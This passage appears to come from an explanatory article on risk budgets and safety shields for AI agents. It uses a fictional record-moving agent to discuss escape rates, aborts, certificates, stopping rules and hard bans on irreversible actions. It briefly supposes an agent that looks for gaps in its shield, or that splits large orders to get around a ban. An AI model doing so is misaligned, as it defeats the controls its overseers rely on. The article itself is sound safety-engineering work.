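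Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993 and concluded that statistical testing cannot establish its reliability. They also found that models that extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and correct faults still need far too much testing.

Another proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But if one in a thousand of each version's failures comes from a misunderstanding that both teams share, both fail once in 100 million hours, a rate ten times the limit. Ruling out such a small overlap would take about as much testing as the direct method. Butler and Finelli therefore rejected the assumption of independence at these rates.

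Regulators deal with this by looking at how a company develops its software. The FAA calls this development assurance and uses it for complex systems because methods designed for simpler systems might miss some failures. It combines checks on the development process, tests that the software meets its requirements, and structured analysis of how systems interact. The FAA's launch rules likewise set no failure rate for software. They require the operator to identify every piece of software that could endanger the public, whether it works as intended, does something else or doesn't work at all. A team independent of the developers must test the most critical pieces, and nobody may approve their own work.

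These measures probably make faults rarer, but they don't give a company a number for its risk budget. Testing can supply such a number for an AI agent's shield, because the rates are less extreme. Showing that at most one check in a million fails takes three million checks without a failure, or 6,000 runs of 500 steps. The result applies only to the kinds of action that the agent proposed in those tests.

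### A budget for one run

Suppose the company runs the record-moving agent for 500 steps behind a shield like the one Baheri and Wei built. The inputs in this table are invented.

| Source of risk | Input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Certified risk | calculated from logs | 1.00% |
| Wrong certificate | 99% confidence | 1.00% |
| Imperfect state description | η = 0.00001 over 500 steps | 0.25% |
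| Actions that escape the check | 1 in a million per step | 0.05% |
| Failed aborts | 5% of runs need one, 2% of those fail | 0.10% |
| **Total** | | **2.40%** |

If the probabilities were known exactly, 500 careful steps would carry a risk of 0.52%, so a certified risk of 1% allows for moderate uncertainty in the logs. The third entry, $T\eta/2$, allows for history that the state leaves out.

The company can add these numbers even though the sources of risk are not independent. Compare the real agent with an otherwise identical one whose shield never misses a forbidden action and whose aborts always work. If the certificate is right, this second agent loses the records with probability at most 1.25%, which is the certified risk plus the allowance for missing history. The two agents behave identically until the real agent's shield misses a forbidden action or one of its aborts fails. By Boole's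 inequality, the probability of either happening is at most 0.15%, so the real agent's risk is at most 1.4%. Adding the 1% chance that the certificate is wrong gives a total risk of at most 2.4%.

This last step is pessimistic because it counts every run under a wrong certificate as a loss. If the certificate is only slightly wrong, the true risk might be 1.2%. But the theorem does not limit the size of the error, so the company cannot claim a smaller figure.

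The abort entry does not require independence either, because 2% is the failure rate among runs in which operators need an abort. Drills may understate this rate if technicians practise only in W, since operators are most likely to call for an abort when the records are damaged. An abort from D fails 1.4% of the time within two steps, which leaves 0.6% of the 2% for the abort mechanism. At the breakage rate assumed earlier, technicians would have to test the mechanism at least every five days.

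### Which entries are least certain

The company chooses its confidence level and calculates the certified risk, so it can trade one against the other. Raising the confidence to 99.9% cuts the second entry from 1% to 0.1% but widens the uncertainty around each estimated probability by about 15%. A loss requires damage and then a failed repair, and the uncertainty widens for both, so the certified risk would rise to 1.4% at most. The total would still fall to about 1.9% or less without any new logs.

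The other inputs are harder to justify. Baheri and Wei describe η as a declared tolerance, so engineers state how much missing history could matter and then look for evidence against that statement. No realistic log could confirm a value as small as 0.00001. Even if the company had records of about 80 million careful steps after each kind of history, a difference of that size in how often careful steps cause damage would be no larger than the typical error from chance. Engineers therefore have to justify a small η by how the database works.

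The escape rate depends on what counts as a step. In Baheri and Wei's test, a blocked proposal did not count as a step, and the run halted only after four refusals in a row. Each completed step could therefore involve up to four checks. If one check in a million fails, 500 steps could add 0.2% to the escape risk instead of 0.05%.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tested three language models behind software that priced their actions on a live database. The models differed in how many more actions they proposed after a refusal, so a company that replaces its model can keep Baheri and Wei's certificate but has to estimate the escape rate again. The rate could be much higher for an agent that looks for gaps in the shield.

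The table shows the total if the less certain inputs are ten times worse than assumed.

| Change | New contribution | New total |
|---|---|---|
| η is 0.0001 | 2.5% | 4.65% |
| 1 action in 100,000 escapes the check | 0.5% | 2.85% |
| 20% of needed aborts fail | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| All of these | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The budget leaves out some risks. The 1% for a wrong certificate covers only logs that were misleading by chance. It does not cover a badly chosen safe state or a broken assumption, such as an outcome the engineers left off their list. The company can check for these problems but has no sound way to give them a probability.

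### A thousand runs under one certificate

If the certificate is right, 1,000 runs lose the records at most 14 times on average. If the runs are independent and the risk is exactly 1.4%, the number of losses will usually be between 7 and 21.

All 1,000 runs rely on the same logs, so if the certificate is wrong, it is wrong for all of them. Multiplying the full 2.4% by 1,000 gives 24 expected losses, but that figure averages a 99% chance of about 14 losses with a 1% chance of an unknown number, possibly all 1,000. A company should therefore report the 1.4% and the 99% confidence separately.

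The chance of issuing at least one wrong certificate grows with the number of certificates, not the number of runs. If the company collects fresh logs and issues a new certificate each month, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve is wrong is about 11%, but each wrong certificate affects only one month's runs. This schedule would suit a company that could survive a month of runs under a wrong certificate but not a year of them.

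Losses are also evidence about whether the certificate is correct. If each run's risk is at most 1.4% and the runs are independent, the chance of six or more losses in the first 100 runs is at most about 0.3%. If a sixth loss occurs in those runs, the company should stop all the agents, since either the certificate is probably wrong or the runs probably failed from a shared cause. This rule applies only after losses have occurred, so the company still needs a limit that applies before any loss.

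If the company could not tolerate even one loss, it would need a much smaller risk budget. To keep the chance of any loss in 1,000 runs below 5%, it could allow a risk of only about 0.005% per run, and the actions that escape the check already contribute ten times that much.

### What a complete statement contains

For the fictional company, a complete statement might read:

> In a run of at most 500 steps, the probability that the records become unrecoverable is at most 1.4%. This includes runs in which an operator calls for an abort. An abort takes at most two steps and leaves the records consistent, the agent without access to them, and no scheduled tasks running. The company has 99% confidence in the 1.4% figure, provided that its list of possible outcomes is complete and that the database software, the agent's tools and its permissions do not change. The statement covers 1,000 runs.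 After the last of them, or after a sixth loss in the first 100 runs, no new run may start until the company has issued a new certificate. Runs in progress repair any damage and then stop.

Leaving out any of these items would make the promise ambiguous or misleading:

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Safe state | A halted agent counts as safe while its scheduled tasks go on running. |
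| Horizon | A risk of 1.4% could refer to one step or to a year. |
| Time for an abort | From D, one step gives a 10% chance of loss and two steps give 1.4%. |
| Risk | "Reliable" could mean one failure in a hundred or one in a billion. |
| Confidence | Readers take an estimate from a few logs for a known probability. |
| Model assumptions | Nobody notices when a software update makes the figure invalid. |
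| Number of runs | Readers may think that 1.4% is the chance of any loss at all. |
| What happens when the budget is spent | The agent carries on, or stops in a dangerous state. |

The last item needs particular care. Stopping at once in D is dangerous, so the company has to reserve enough of the budget for repairs.

People will also want exceptions. In the design by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, a manager who approves an action beyond the budget grants a separate allowance instead of raising the limit. The software charges the action to that allowance and records it as a risk that someone chose to take, so the original budget still shows how much risk the agents took without special approval. A company also has to decide how often the budget resets. A short period limits sudden bursts of risky actions, while a long one limits the slow accumulation of risk.

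The agent's 1.4% depends on its inputs, just as the shared account of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler depends on its charges. The company can ensure that no run exceeds 500 steps and that every proposed action goes to the shield, but not that the inputs are correct.

### Hard rules for a few irreversible actions

A company could also forbid some actions outright, whatever their probability of causing harm. Aircraft rules do something similar alongside their numerical limits. Designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions, such as failures so physically implausible that nobody expects them ever to happen.

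For the record-moving agent, this rule would forbid fast steps, because one bad outcome leads directly to L. It would also forbid wiping both databases. It would allow careful steps, because a loss then requires both damage and a failed repair. The rule requires no probability estimates, and the agent cannot use up spare risk on a forbidden action, as some of the optimal plans did.

A hard rule is also useful where the probability is impossible to estimate. The FAA requires particular design features or specific reliability tests for emergency exits and lighting, rather than an estimate of how likely they are to fail, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation. Under its brake rule, a single failure may at most double the aircraft's stopping distance.

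Chen makes a similar argument about AI agents. In his framework, software puts a price on each risky action and carries it out only if the price fits within a reserve. Otherwise it does something safer: it records a proposed deletion without carrying it out, prepares a large payment for a person to approve, or leaves commitments to outside parties for a human operator to handle. Chen argues that one party cannot undo an obligation to another alone, and that this "cannot be priced at any budget". Taken literally, that means a person must decide on every such commitment. The threshold for a large payment is also fixed, so an agent cannot treat a large refund as a small one even if it has plenty of reserve left.

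One objection is that hard rules also fail. Software has to recognise the forbidden action, and if it misses one in a million, there is a 39% chance that at least one escapes during 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The rule is only as strong as the escape rate in the budget, even if its wording is absolute. Human review has the same weakness. If each run produced three requests and the reviewer wrongly approved one in a thousand, 1,000 runs would average three wrong approvals.

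Hard rules also don't limit the risk that builds up over many permitted careful steps. An agent could get around a ban on large orders by splitting them into small ones. The single-failure rule depends on someone knowing that a careful step can never lead directly to L.

A probability limit handles these cases better. It lets the agent do work that carries some risk, and it lets the company add up small risks over a run and across a fleet and compare a faster plan with a safer one. Critics can answer that the probability of a very rare disaster is often a guess, and that a written allowance for loss may encourage people to use it. On the first point, the FAA advises that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable.

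The two approaches can cover different actions, depending on what the agent needs to do. The record-moving agent never has to delete a backup, wipe a database or send records outside the company, so forbidding these actions doesn't interfere with its task. It cannot move any records without careful steps, so the probability limit has to cover those.
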